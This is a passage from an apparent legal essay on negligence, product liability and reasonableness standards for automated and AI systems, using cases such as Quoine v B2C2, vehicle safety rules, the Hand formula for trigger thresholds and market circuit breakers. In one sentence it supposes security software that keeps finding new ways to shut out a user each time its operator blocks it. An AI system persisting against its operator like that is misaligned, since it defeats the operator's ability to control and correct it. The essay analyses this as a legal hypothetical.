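But an emergency can also leave someone without a good option, and more time does not always provide one. Justice Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Barnes* lists an officer's options when a driver pulls away: let the driver go, give chase, shoot at the tires, or grab hold of the car. Each endangers somebody. He meant to show how hard it is to choose in a few seconds, but an engineer with a month to study the same options would not find a safe one either. A designer can therefore truthfully say that every available response would have hurt someone. The designer does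 not need the emergency allowance to make this argument, because it concerns what care could have achieved.

The second premise is true of types of event but not of particular ones. The engineers had time to think about people falling in front of trains, though not about Milton Rivera. A team with 50,000 working hours and a list of 10,000 situations can spend an average of five hours on each, far more than the train operator had, but it spends none on a situation missing from the list. The dispute will then be about whether a careful team would have listed it. People in the supply chain also had time to consider different things. A transit authority that bought the finished train could choose its speed into stations, but may have had no way to examine the braking software.

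Even if both premises hold, the engineers lose only the allowance made for emergencies. They are not liable for every bad outcome, because a court would still ask whether the design was reasonable. A train that braked hard for every shadow on the track would make standing passengers stumble, as the girl in *Bello* did, and some would be hurt, so a reasonable design has to accept some risk of braking late. This limited argument seems right to me in principle, though few courts have had to rule on it.

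However, a human who steps in at the last moment, such as a remote supervisor with two seconds to stop the driverless train, could claim the allowance personally. The company that gave the supervisor only two seconds could not easily claim it, because the doctrine does not protect those who created the emergency.

### What the programmer knew in *Quoine v B2C2*

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a related problem in a contract dispute, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange whose customers could trade with borrowed coins. Its software continually estimated what each borrower would gain or lose by closing their positions at current prices. If the borrower's collateral looked too small, the software closed the positions at the best available price without contacting the borrower. This forced closing was an automated defensive action against the threat of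 the borrower defaulting.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to make the matching changes to the program that placed its own buy and sell orders. Quoine did about 98 per cent of the market-making on the exchange (continually offering prices at which others can trade), so the supply of orders slowly ran down. By 19 April so few orders were left that two customers who had borrowed the currency ether appeared unable to repay. The software started buying ether for them at whatever price was available.

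The forced closing eventually reached the offers of B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when his software found too few orders to work from, while the market price had been about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the exchange, Quoine, charged the two customers about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. The forced closing was a false activation, because Quoine's own failure had made the customers look insolvent.

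Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had traded by mistake. That defence depends partly on what the other side knew or should have known about the mistake, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

Chief Justice Menon, writing for four of the five judges, looked instead at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its behaviour could be traced back to him. The trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the code. Menon extended the period up to the moment of each contract, because a programmer might learn of a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it. The court asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would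 accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. It found that he mainly wanted to keep his software running and protect his firm if something unexpected happened. To know of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract, and B2C2 won on breach of contract.

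Quoine had proposed that the court instead imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. The majority called this artificial, because the traders had chosen to deal through algorithms and had not bargained for a last look. American courts had similarly refused to ask what the absent owner of a spring gun would have believed if he had been there.

Judge Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since B2C2 recognised the error at once and nobody suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen realised afterwards and, if anything,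 suggested he had not planned to exploit a mistake.

*Quoine* supports judging an automated response by what people knew when they designed it and while they could still change it. But looking back to the design stage helped B2C2, because Boonen had not thought in any detail about how trades at his price might come about. A programmer's failure to think ahead can help the defence when liability depends on knowledge, but in negligence that failure may itself be the fault. If the two customers had sued Quoine for negligence, and its contract terms had not barred the claim, they could have asked why forced closing had no price limit. Quoine could hardly have defended the omission by saying that its software had to act quickly. Mance's test is attractive for a trade that someone can reverse the next morning, but it offers less to a person who has been physically injured.

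### Unforeseen situations and learned responses

A designer has had no time to think about a situation that nobody could have imagined, and so resembles the bus driver more than the spring-gun owner. But negligence law already protects the designer in that case, because it does not require precautions against unforeseeable harm.

The designer can also expect unforeseen events and choose how the system should respond to them. Boonen did this when he set his fallback price. Another programmer might have made the software stop trading when it ran out of orders. A driverless train can slow down when its sensors give conflicting readings, although stopping altogether might be dangerous in a tunnel filling with smoke. Designers have time to choose these fallbacks, so a court can judge the choice without any allowance for haste.

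Learned systems raise a harder objection. If a car's driving model swerves in a way that no engineer selected, one could argue that the decision arose during the emergency and should get the emergency allowance. The majority in *Quoine* relied heavily on the fact that B2C2's software was deterministic, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own.

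The court described deterministic software as always giving the same output for the same input and being unable to develop its own responses to varying conditions. A trained model with fixed settings can fit the first part of this description, but arguably not the second, since it responds to scenes that nobody programmed it to handle. The description therefore does not settle how to treat such a model.

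Neither reason for the emergency allowance, fear or lack of time, fits the model very well. The model does not become too frightened to think. It may be short of time, but the manufacturer decided beforehand how to trade accuracy for speed, for instance by installing a small model that answers in 50 milliseconds instead of a more accurate one that needs 500. The manufacturer also had time to test the model and limit what it could do. If the model keeps learning after the sale, the manufacturer could test less of its eventual behaviour, but it had time to decide whether to allow that learning.

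### Stopping distance and hindsight

A car cannot stop instantly, however well its response is planned. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 20 metres in that time and hits the pedestrian at full speed.

An automated system that reacts in 0.2 seconds covers 2.7 metres before it brakes. A hard stop on a dry road has a deceleration *a* of about 7 metres per second squared, so the braking distance from speed *v* is *v*²/2*a*, or 12.8 metres. The car needs 15.5 metres to stop, and it hits the pedestrian at about 20 miles per hour. The system does much better than the human driver, but no braking software could have prevented the collision from that point.

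At 20 miles per hour, the same car would have stopped in 7.5 metres. The designer had time to decide how fast the car should pass a row of parked vehicles, so the claimant can challenge that speed instead of the braking. Driving at 30 was not necessarily careless, since cars that crawled past every parked van would delay everyone behind them and might provoke dangerous overtaking. But the collision became unavoidable only when the pedestrian appeared, and a court that considered only what happened from then on would repeat the lower courts' mistake in *Barnes*.

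Hindsight is a problem for designers as well as for police officers. After a crash, everyone knows which of the 10,000 listed situations mattered, and having spent only five hours on it can look negligent. Designers deserve protection from this, for a reason unrelated to how much time they had. A court can protect them by judging their work on what the test results and incident reports showed before the crash. Following *Quoine*, the court could include reports that arrived after release, while the manufacturer could still have issued an update.

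### Vehicle rules in Germany, Britain and the United States

Germany has legislated for crashes that a car cannot avoid. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, requires cars that drive themselves in approved areas to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority, so it should hit a parked van rather than a person. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics, such as age.

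A human driver who swerved away from a child and towards an old man would probably receive the allowance for emergencies, whatever she was thinking, but a manufacturer that programmed the same preference would breach the statute. This distinction treats the designer as having had time to choose, but it does not settle which way the car should turn or whether two lives count for more than one.

A vehicle's keeper can be liable even for an unavoidable accident. Under section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act, the keeper is generally liable for injuries without proof of fault, except in cases of force majeure. Section 17 can excuse a keeper for an unavoidable event when the keepers of two vehicles claim against each other, but not if a defect in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment caused the event.

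The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In the parked-car example, a careful driver at 30 miles per hour would also have hit the pedestrian, and at a higher speed. The comparison may therefore let the machine benefit from the limits of human reaction times, even though its designers had time to plan its response. The Act restricts this benefit by also requiring the principles to aim for better road safety overall, which calls for evidence from many journeys rather than one crash. The standard governs which vehicles may use the roads. Compensation is covered by separate legislation from 2018, under which the insurer generally pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to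 implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets numerical requirements for a programmed emergency response. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), by the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the standard as requiring collision warnings and automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians on all new light vehicles. Under the original rule of May 2024, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 miles per hour. The system must also work at higher speeds, up to about 90 miles per hour, but the car does not have to pass a no-contact test at those speeds.

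The standard also tests for false activations. In one test, the car drives at 50 miles per hour over a steel plate of the kind laid over roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. It fails if the system adds braking of 0.25 *g* or more, roughly a third of the braking in a hard stop. If a car brakes hard for a harmless plate on a motorway, the driver behind may have to swerve into a barrier. That driver could claim the emergency allowance if she had kept a sensible distance, but the carmaker would have trouble claiming it because such plates are common.

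The deadline for carmakers is September 2029, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reported in April 2026 that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left it unclear when the rule would take effect and in what form. Even if the rule survives unchanged, under federal law complying with a safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. A carmaker could pass both false-activation tests and still have to explain to a jury why its system braked for the shadow of a bridge, especially if it had complaints about such shadows on file.

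## What counts as reasonable conduct by an AI system

Negligence law normally judges people. If a car automatically brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge, a court examines how the carmaker designed and tested the braking system. But a court could also judge the braking itself by comparing it with what a good driver or another automated system would have done. The two inquiries can give different answers because a careful team may still release a system that makes a terrible mistake.

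Suppose a technician at the hospital sees one ambiguous alert and disconnects the drug-chart server without checking what the server does, and a patient is injured as a result. The technician was careless, and the hospital would ordinarily have to compensate the patient because employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work. If software disconnects the server on the same evidence, the patient has to show that somebody was careless earlier, when buying, testing or configuring the software. If everyone took care, the patient may get nothing for a mistake that would have led to compensation had a person made it.

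Mismatches like this have led several scholars to propose standards for the system's own conduct. Under these proposals, a person or company, not the software, would still be sued and pay any damages.

### A computer doing a worker's job

Abbott (2018) notes in *The Reasonable Computer* that American manufacturers face strict liability for many defective products, so a company may pay more when its machine causes an accident than when an employee does, even if the machine is safer. In his example, a crane operator who misjudges the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by is liable for carelessness. If a crane tips over in normal use, the manufacturer is strictly liable for the defect. When a computer runs the crane and misjudges the drop-off point, the law treats the crane as defective, but Abbott thinks the accident is closer to the operator's mistake because the computer was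 doing the operator's job.

He proposed that the manufacturer must first prove that the computer is safer on average than a person. If the manufacturer can't, strict liability still applies. If it can, the court asks whether the computer's act was negligent, as it would for a human worker, and disregards how well the company designed the computer. Claimants could contest the safety figures. If Tesla predicted one death per 200 million miles and the cars turned out to cause one per 50 million, strict liability would apply again.

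A system's good average performance changes only the test that a court applies to a particular accident. Abbott discussed software that reads medical scans better than doctors overall but is worse at finding lung cancer. If it misses a cancer that a doctor should have found, its maker will probably be liable.

For the security robot, this approach would allow something close to the defense of reasonable mistake that *State v. Green* denied to the absent owner of a spring gun. If a manufacturer showed that its robots shoot fewer harmless people than guards do, a court would judge each shooting as if a guard had fired. But Abbott was writing about accidents, such as dropped steel frames, and it is not obvious that the rule should extend to a robot that shoots the person it aimed at.

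Abbott also expected that once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts would judge people against computers. He imagined a driver going 40 miles per hour who hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, however quickly she reacted. The claimant would have to show that the defendant could practicably have used a computer, so a driver would not be liable for failing to use an automated car that cost a million dollars.

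Chagal-Feferkorn similarly objected that the law governing a patient's wrong diagnosis depends on whether a doctor or an algorithm made it. One objection to judging the algorithm is that asking whether it acted reasonably may be no different in practice from asking whether its programmer did. The hospital case suggests that the answers can differ, since the programmer may have been careful even though no competent technician would have made the disconnection.

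*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) examines how a court would apply such a standard and proposes a "reasonable algorithm" test that allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. A security robot does not tire at four in the morning as a guard does, so comparing it with a human at that hour sets too low a standard. The robot may also mistake a folded umbrella for a rifle in a way that no guard would, and its owner could hardly defend that error by pointing to the robot's alertness.

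### A combined injury rate for people and machines

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes judging an algorithm against both people and other algorithms. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all human and AI actors engaged in the same type of conduct. Diamantis argues that human performance alone sets too low a bar for tasks at which AI can and should do better, and that many fields have too few algorithms to compare.

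If AI systems drive a share *s* of all miles, the combined injury rate is (1 − *s*) times the human rate plus *s* times the AI rate. Suppose human drivers cause 1.9 injuries per million miles and AI systems cause 0.8 on average. When AI systems drive 10 per cent of the miles, the combined rate is 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 1.79, so a system that causes 1.5 injuries per million miles passes. When they drive 60 per cent, the combined rate falls to 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 1.24, and the same system fails with no change to its code. It stops passing when the AI share reaches about 36 per cent.

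Diamantis claims this tightening as one advantage of the test. Another is that the test works when there are few algorithms. If only one AI system is on the road, the combined rate includes that system's record, so the system passes exactly when it is safer than the human drivers.

He also claims that the test encourages firms to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and only those. With the invented figures, whether this is true depends on what a new system replaces. At a 60 per cent AI share, the system that causes 1.5 injuries per million miles fails the test, even though it would prevent 0.4 injuries per million miles if it replaced human drivers. At a 10 per cent share it passes, even though it would add 0.7 if it replaced other AI systems.

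A standard based on the average can also be too lenient on everyone. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges, and their owner pointed out that few tugs carried radios. Judge Learned Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this passage in arguing that general negligence principles can usually cope with new technology. If a cheap software change would halve the injuries from the 1.5 system, leaving it out looks careless, even in a year when the system beats the combined rate. The earlier survey that Patel and colleagues build on suggests that ordinary people also expect more than the average.

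To calculate a rate of harm for a defensive system, a court would have to decide which harms to count. The rate has to include harm from missed threats as well as injuries the software causes. Otherwise, software that never disconnected anything would have a perfect record even if attackers encrypted a hospital's files. The court would also need a denominator to replace miles driven, which is used for vehicles. Measuring harm per alarm would make software that raises many trivial alarms look safer than it is, and measuring harm per day would do the same for software that guards systems nobody attacks.

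### Agents without intentions

Some legal questions depend on a state of mind instead of a standard of care. Battery requires intention, and self-defence requires a belief in danger. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) feared that people could escape liability that requires intention by using programs that have none.

One proposal is for the law to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to meet a standard of reasonableness, whatever they actually thought. Where the law already holds humans to a higher standard, as it does trustees, that standard would also apply to people who use a program to do the same work.

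One argument is that the law considers what people were thinking mainly to protect human freedom. American prosecutors have to show that a person who made threats online understood that the threats would frighten someone, partly because people who fear making a legal mistake may avoid lawful speech. A program has no liberty to lose, and fear of prosecution does not silence it. The same reasoning seems to apply to reasonable mistakes in self-defense. The law excuses a frightened householder because people need to be able to defend themselves without risking prison for every honest error, and a robot has no such need.

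Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. This would stop a warehouse owner from arguing that his robot had no intent to cause harm. It does not settle whether he may plead the robot's mistake as a defense, because an employer already has that defense when a human guard makes a mistake.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when AI conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. A tripwire's action would presumably never count as intentional, but security software's conduct might if the software found a new way to shut out a user each time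 its operator blocked the last one.

### The Hand formula and where to set the trigger

Judge Hand also gave the best-known formula for reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* times *L*.

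Suppose the hospital's software has a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly disconnecting the drug-chart server, which would cause $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. If printing the charts every evening costs $20,000 a year and would prevent the harm, the hospital is negligent if it doesn't print them.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for the trigger. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is really under way. If the system acts and there is no attack, it causes a wrongful loss *W*. If it does not act and there is an attack, the victims suffer a loss *L* that action would have averted. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

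*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If *W* is $1 million and *L* is $9 million, the system should disconnect a hospital server when the probability of an attack exceeds 10 per cent. The threshold is this low because the loss from an attack is nine times the loss from a wrongful disconnection. If disconnection is just as disruptive during a real attack, the threshold rises slightly to *W*/*L*, or about 11 per cent. This second threshold follows Hand's own formula, with *W* as the burden.

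The threshold should differ between machines. If disconnecting a receptionist's computer would stop the same attack and a wrongful disconnection costs only $10,000, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. So a court would have good reason to criticise a hospital that used one setting for both machines.

*L* is the loss that automatic action prevents beyond what would have been prevented without it. If the software could instead alert a technician who would prevent half the damage, *L* falls to $4.5 million and the threshold for the server rises to about 18 per cent. This may be why a vendor can sensibly reserve automatic action for near-certain cases.

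These thresholds assume that whoever sets the trigger bears both losses. Suppose the hospital bears only $200,000 of the $1 million cost of a false activation, because the rest falls on patients who will never sue. Its own threshold drops to 0.2/9.2, or about 2.2 per cent. When the probability of an attack is 5 per cent, acting has an expected cost of $950,000 and averts an expected loss of $450,000, so it does net harm. The hospital still gains by acting, because its share of the expected cost is only $190,000. Even a competent, well-meaning defender will therefore act too readily if it can pass on the cost of false activations.

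The distortion can also lead to too few disconnections. A hospital that disconnects an infected server may protect other hospitals on the same network. If it bears the full $1 million cost of a wrongful disconnection but only $3 million of the loss from an attack, it will disconnect only when the probability of an attack exceeds 25 per cent, a threshold that is too high because it leaves out the losses to other hospitals.

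Bohlen and Burns objected to weighing life and limb against property, and the same objection can be raised against putting a monetary value on a patient's injury. It is weaker in a hospital, where both sides of the calculation include harm to patients. A more practical difficulty is that the people who set the trigger rarely know *p*.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose one in every 10,000 events on a network is an attack. The software detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless events. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be right, although a buyer could easily suppose that 99 per cent will be.

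Out of a million events, 100 are attacks, and the software detects 99 of them. It also raises false alarms for 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events, or 1 per cent. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are right, because harmless events are so much more common than attacks.

That is far below the 10 per cent threshold for the drug-chart server, and below even the 2.2 per cent threshold for a hospital that ignored most of the harm to patients. To reach 10 per cent, the software would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,100, or it could wait for a second detector to raise an alarm. If the second detector is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, two alarms together are right almost half the time. At QNET, two detection engines raised alerts within the same second, but that is good evidence only if the engines do not tend to make the same mistakes.

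Microsoft's figure of 99 per cent precision reflects the frequency of attacks only in the events on which Microsoft measured it. If attacks are ten times rarer at a particular hospital, about 91 per cent of the events the same software flags there will be attacks. A court judging the hospital's care could reasonably ask whether anyone checked the figure against the hospital's own records. If a machine-learning model triggers the action, a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent probability of attack. Someone has to test how often events with that score turn out to be attacks.

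### Errors that more care would not have prevented

Checks like these concern the people behind the system. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) doubted that negligence law could keep holding such people responsible. He wrote mainly about tools that advise a human decision-maker, in fields such as medicine and data security, but several of his doubts apply equally to software that acts by itself.

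He argued that no theory of negligence makes people liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. Buyers value AI tools because they find patterns that people cannot see, so a user often cannot tell an error from a success. A few errors are then statistically certain, and no user is at fault for any one of them. AI might reduce the total number of injuries while leaving the people it does injure with no claim in negligence.

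Selbst gave other reasons. People have limited capacity to supervise machines. AI brings software vulnerabilities into decisions that did not previously involve software. In network defence, an attacker could exploit these to trick a hospital's software into disconnecting the hospital's own server. Errors may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

The argument about foreseeability is the easiest to answer. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about autonomous AI agents, argues that a novel or obscure chain of events should not excuse the developer, and the Law Commission took much the same view of its household robot. This must be right for defensive systems, because false activations are a known kind of event and vendors publish figures for them.

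Selbst's point about prevention is harder to answer. A court can use Hand's formula to judge whether the hospital should have printed its charts or exempted the server. But some false activations will remain even after the hospital takes every precaution the formula justifies, and negligence law does not compensate their victims. Selbst thought that negligence law might not adapt unless legislation required AI to be interpretable and transparent, and that other kinds of regulation might serve injured people better. Better explanations would help victims prove that somebody was careless, but would not help those injured when nobody was careless.

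### What an injury rate leaves out

A driver with 30 years of safe driving is still liable if she runs a red light. Mihailis Diamantis discussed a different standard for AI in a 2024 Corporate Crime Reporter interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*. Asked whether there would be no liability if a self-driving car met the standard but malfunctioned and killed someone, he said there would be none if the AI causes fewer accidents than the baseline. Under that standard, there could be no liability even for a mistake that a learner driver would have avoided.

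He proposes this rule because a firm that paid for every death might hold back a system that would prevent more deaths than it caused. But the rule also makes liability jump at the limit. At a 60 per cent AI share, the limit in the worked example is 1,240 injuries per billion miles. A firm pays for none of the injuries if its cars cause 1,230 and for all of them if its cars cause 1,250. When a defensive system is well within the limit, another false activation costs its maker nothing, so the trigger formula gives a threshold of zero. The maker then has no legal reason to require much evidence before the system acts, at least until its record approaches the limit.

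Abbott's test deals better with a single terrible mistake, because the court still examines the particular act after the manufacturer has proved that its system performs well on average. I would be reluctant to give up that examination in a field where one false activation can kill. However, the test requires courts to imagine a reasonable person in the machine's position, which is difficult if no person could have acted within a tenth of a second.

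Errors can also affect some people more than others. Abbott imagined self-driving cars that are better than people at avoiding collisions overall but worse at avoiding white cars. He accepted more collisions with white cars if there were fewer collisions in total and those with white cars were not disproportionately harmful. Under his test, the owner of a white car would still have a good claim if an ordinary driver would have seen the car.

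The hospital's figures could hide a similar pattern. Suppose it has 2,000 machines, and the software wrongly isolates ten of them in a year. If eight of the ten are among the 40 old computers that control infusion pumps, one in five of those computers is wrongly isolated, compared with about one in 1,000 of the other machines. Patients on infusion pumps then carry most of the risk, even though the overall figure is low. A court could compare pump computers only with other pump computers, but a narrower comparison has less data behind it.

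Scarce data is a serious problem even for automated driving. If a system has driven 10 million miles and caused 15 injuries, its measured rate is 1.5 per million miles. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.5, so the true rate could easily be above or below the combined rate of 1.79. After 100 million miles and 150 injuries, the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 1.8. A civil court needs only to find a fact more likely than not, so it might accept the smaller sample. But a software update may change the system, leaving a record of a version that nobody uses. A naval gun or a hospital's security software may never face enough real attacks to have a meaningful rate.

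For rare disasters, there may be no record until it is too late. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that the most advanced AI systems urgently need regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts who can investigate and reduce the risks.

Individual cases also raise problems of proof. Claims in negligence and product liability both depend on what was foreseeable, but Lior (2024) observed in *Holding AI Accountable* that companies often claim not to know how their algorithm reached a harmful decision. *Law Proofing the Future* gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle. The cause might be a coding choice, the training data or an unforeseen interaction between subsystems. A court can avoid some of these problems by judging the system's behaviour. Engineers don't need to know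 the cause to replay the recorded scene to the same software, or to a competitor's, and count how often it swerves.

### Strict liability and defective products

A simpler rule would make whoever uses an automated defence pay for every false activation that hurts someone. The court would then need no comparator. The rule would also correct the hospital's threshold, because a hospital that had to pay the full $1 million would disconnect the server only if the probability of attack were at least 10 per cent.

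The argument is strong where the defender keeps the benefit of the defence, as a warehouse owner does, but weaker where much of the benefit goes to others. A hospital that pays for all its mistakes but receives only a third of the benefit would set its threshold at 25 per cent. Abbott's objection also applies, because a hospital that pays for every error by its software, but only for careless errors by its technicians, has a reason to keep the technicians even if they make more mistakes. The law could remove that reason by making the hospital pay for the technicians' innocent mistakes too, but few legislators would support this.

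Product liability is narrower because the claimant has to prove a defect. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* sets out the three kinds that American law recognises. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, a design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and a warning defect is a failure to give adequate warnings. A false activation is seldom a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the software would have done the same thing.

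So the patient would usually have to argue that the software's design was defective. Many courts use a risk-utility test, which compares the costs and benefits of an alternative design. This test is very close to Hand's formula, even though the claim is called strict liability. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. That test might favor the patient, since few people expect antivirus software to endanger anyone's life.

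Shrestha would apply these rules to automated AI, which follows its programming, but not to AI that learns from its surroundings and makes its own judgments. With the second kind, courts would weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the decision. Abbott rejected this kind of distinction because it makes no difference to someone hit by a car whether the software followed fixed rules or used a neural network. His view seems better for deciding the injured person's claim, but Shrestha's factors could still help a court divide damages between a vendor and a hospital that trained the software on its own network.

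American courts are also unsure when software counts as a product. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, notes that many have recently applied negligence to apps and algorithms, while mass-produced physical goods often face a stricter rule.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider its ability to keep learning after release and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects it introduces through later updates.

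The directive makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or its causal link to the damage once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption. A patient given the wrong dose could therefore win without explaining how the model chose the server, but would still have to persuade the court that a defect was likely.

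Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury and damage to private property. A hospital or airline that loses money because of a faulty security update, as many did after CrowdStrike's in July 2024, has to rely on contract, negligence or some other claim. The directive also puts liability mainly on manufacturers. If the software was sound but a hospital chose a dangerous setting, an injured patient would normally have to prove that the hospital was negligent.

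### Rulings in 2025 and what jurors do with blame

Recent American rulings apply these older tests, and none of the three below adopts a new comparator for AI. In 2025, a New York trial court let product liability and negligence claims about the design of social media algorithms go forward in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a lawsuit over the death of a 15-year-old who was riding on top of a subway train. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) takes the decision as a sign that claims against AI vendors may become viable. But the court decided only whether the case could continue, and the claims concern which videos an app recommends.

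In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge treated the company's chatbot app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design.

*Benavides v. Tesla* is closer to automated defence because it involved a missed threat. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a junction in Florida while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing nearby. In August 2025 a federal jury put one third of the fault on Tesla and the rest on the driver, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The jury had to decide whether the product was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings, but not whether Autopilot had driven as well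 as a reasonable person or better than the average car.

Asking a jury directly whether the system behaved reasonably could have an unwelcome side effect. In an experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself, and about 36 per cent gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again.

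Some of the blame that jurors had assigned to the AI moved to the victim or the user, rather than to the company that deployed the AI. This happened in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured it. The jurors answered an online survey individually and did not deliberate, and none of the cases involved a defensive system. If the hospital's patient has lost $100,000 and ten percentage points of blame move to her, most American states would reduce her damages by $10,000. In the few states that still follow the rule of contributory negligence, she would get nothing.

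## Market circuit breakers: how triggers are set and what the evidence shows

A circuit breaker is a published rule that pauses or limits trading for everyone when prices cross a set level. It differs from the controls inside a single firm, such as those whose failure nearly ruined the trading company Knight Capital in 2012. A stock exchange in the United States must publish its trigger and get a regulator's approval before using it, whereas a hospital chooses its security software settings in private, and outsiders seldom examine them until something goes wrong.

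Nobody decides whether a particular fall in prices deserves a pause, so a circuit breaker can make both kinds of error. It can halt trading while prices are simply adjusting to bad news, which is a false activation, or let trading continue through a collapse that has little to do with what the companies are worth, which is a missed threat.

### The rule for the whole market

Trading halts across the American stock market when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close. The first two halts last 15 minutes each, and the third closes the market for the day. If the index had closed at 6,000, the triggers would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and industry advisers, the halts cover all trading in stocks and stock options.

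Each of the 15-minute pauses can occur only once a day. If the index recovers to 5,700 after the first pause and then drops back to 5,580, trading continues. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20 per cent trigger still operates. A pause that began at 3:25 would last until 3:40, leaving little time to reopen thousands of stocks before the 4:00 close.

The rule also does not cover slower declines. An index that lost 6.9 per cent on each of three days would fall from 6,000 to about 4,842, more than 19 per cent, without triggering a halt.

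After a pause, each stock reopens through an auction. The exchange collects buy and sell orders and finds the single price that matches as many of them as possible. In ordinary trading, by contrast, a large sell order immediately takes whatever bids are there, however low.

### Limit Up-Limit Down for a stock at $100

A second rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, applies to one stock at a time. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the procedure. For a large company whose stock trades at about $100, it works like this:

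1. A data processor averages the prices of the stock's trades over the past five minutes. The result, here $100, is the reference price.
2. The processor sets price bands 5 per cent below and above it, at $95 and $105. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the bands.
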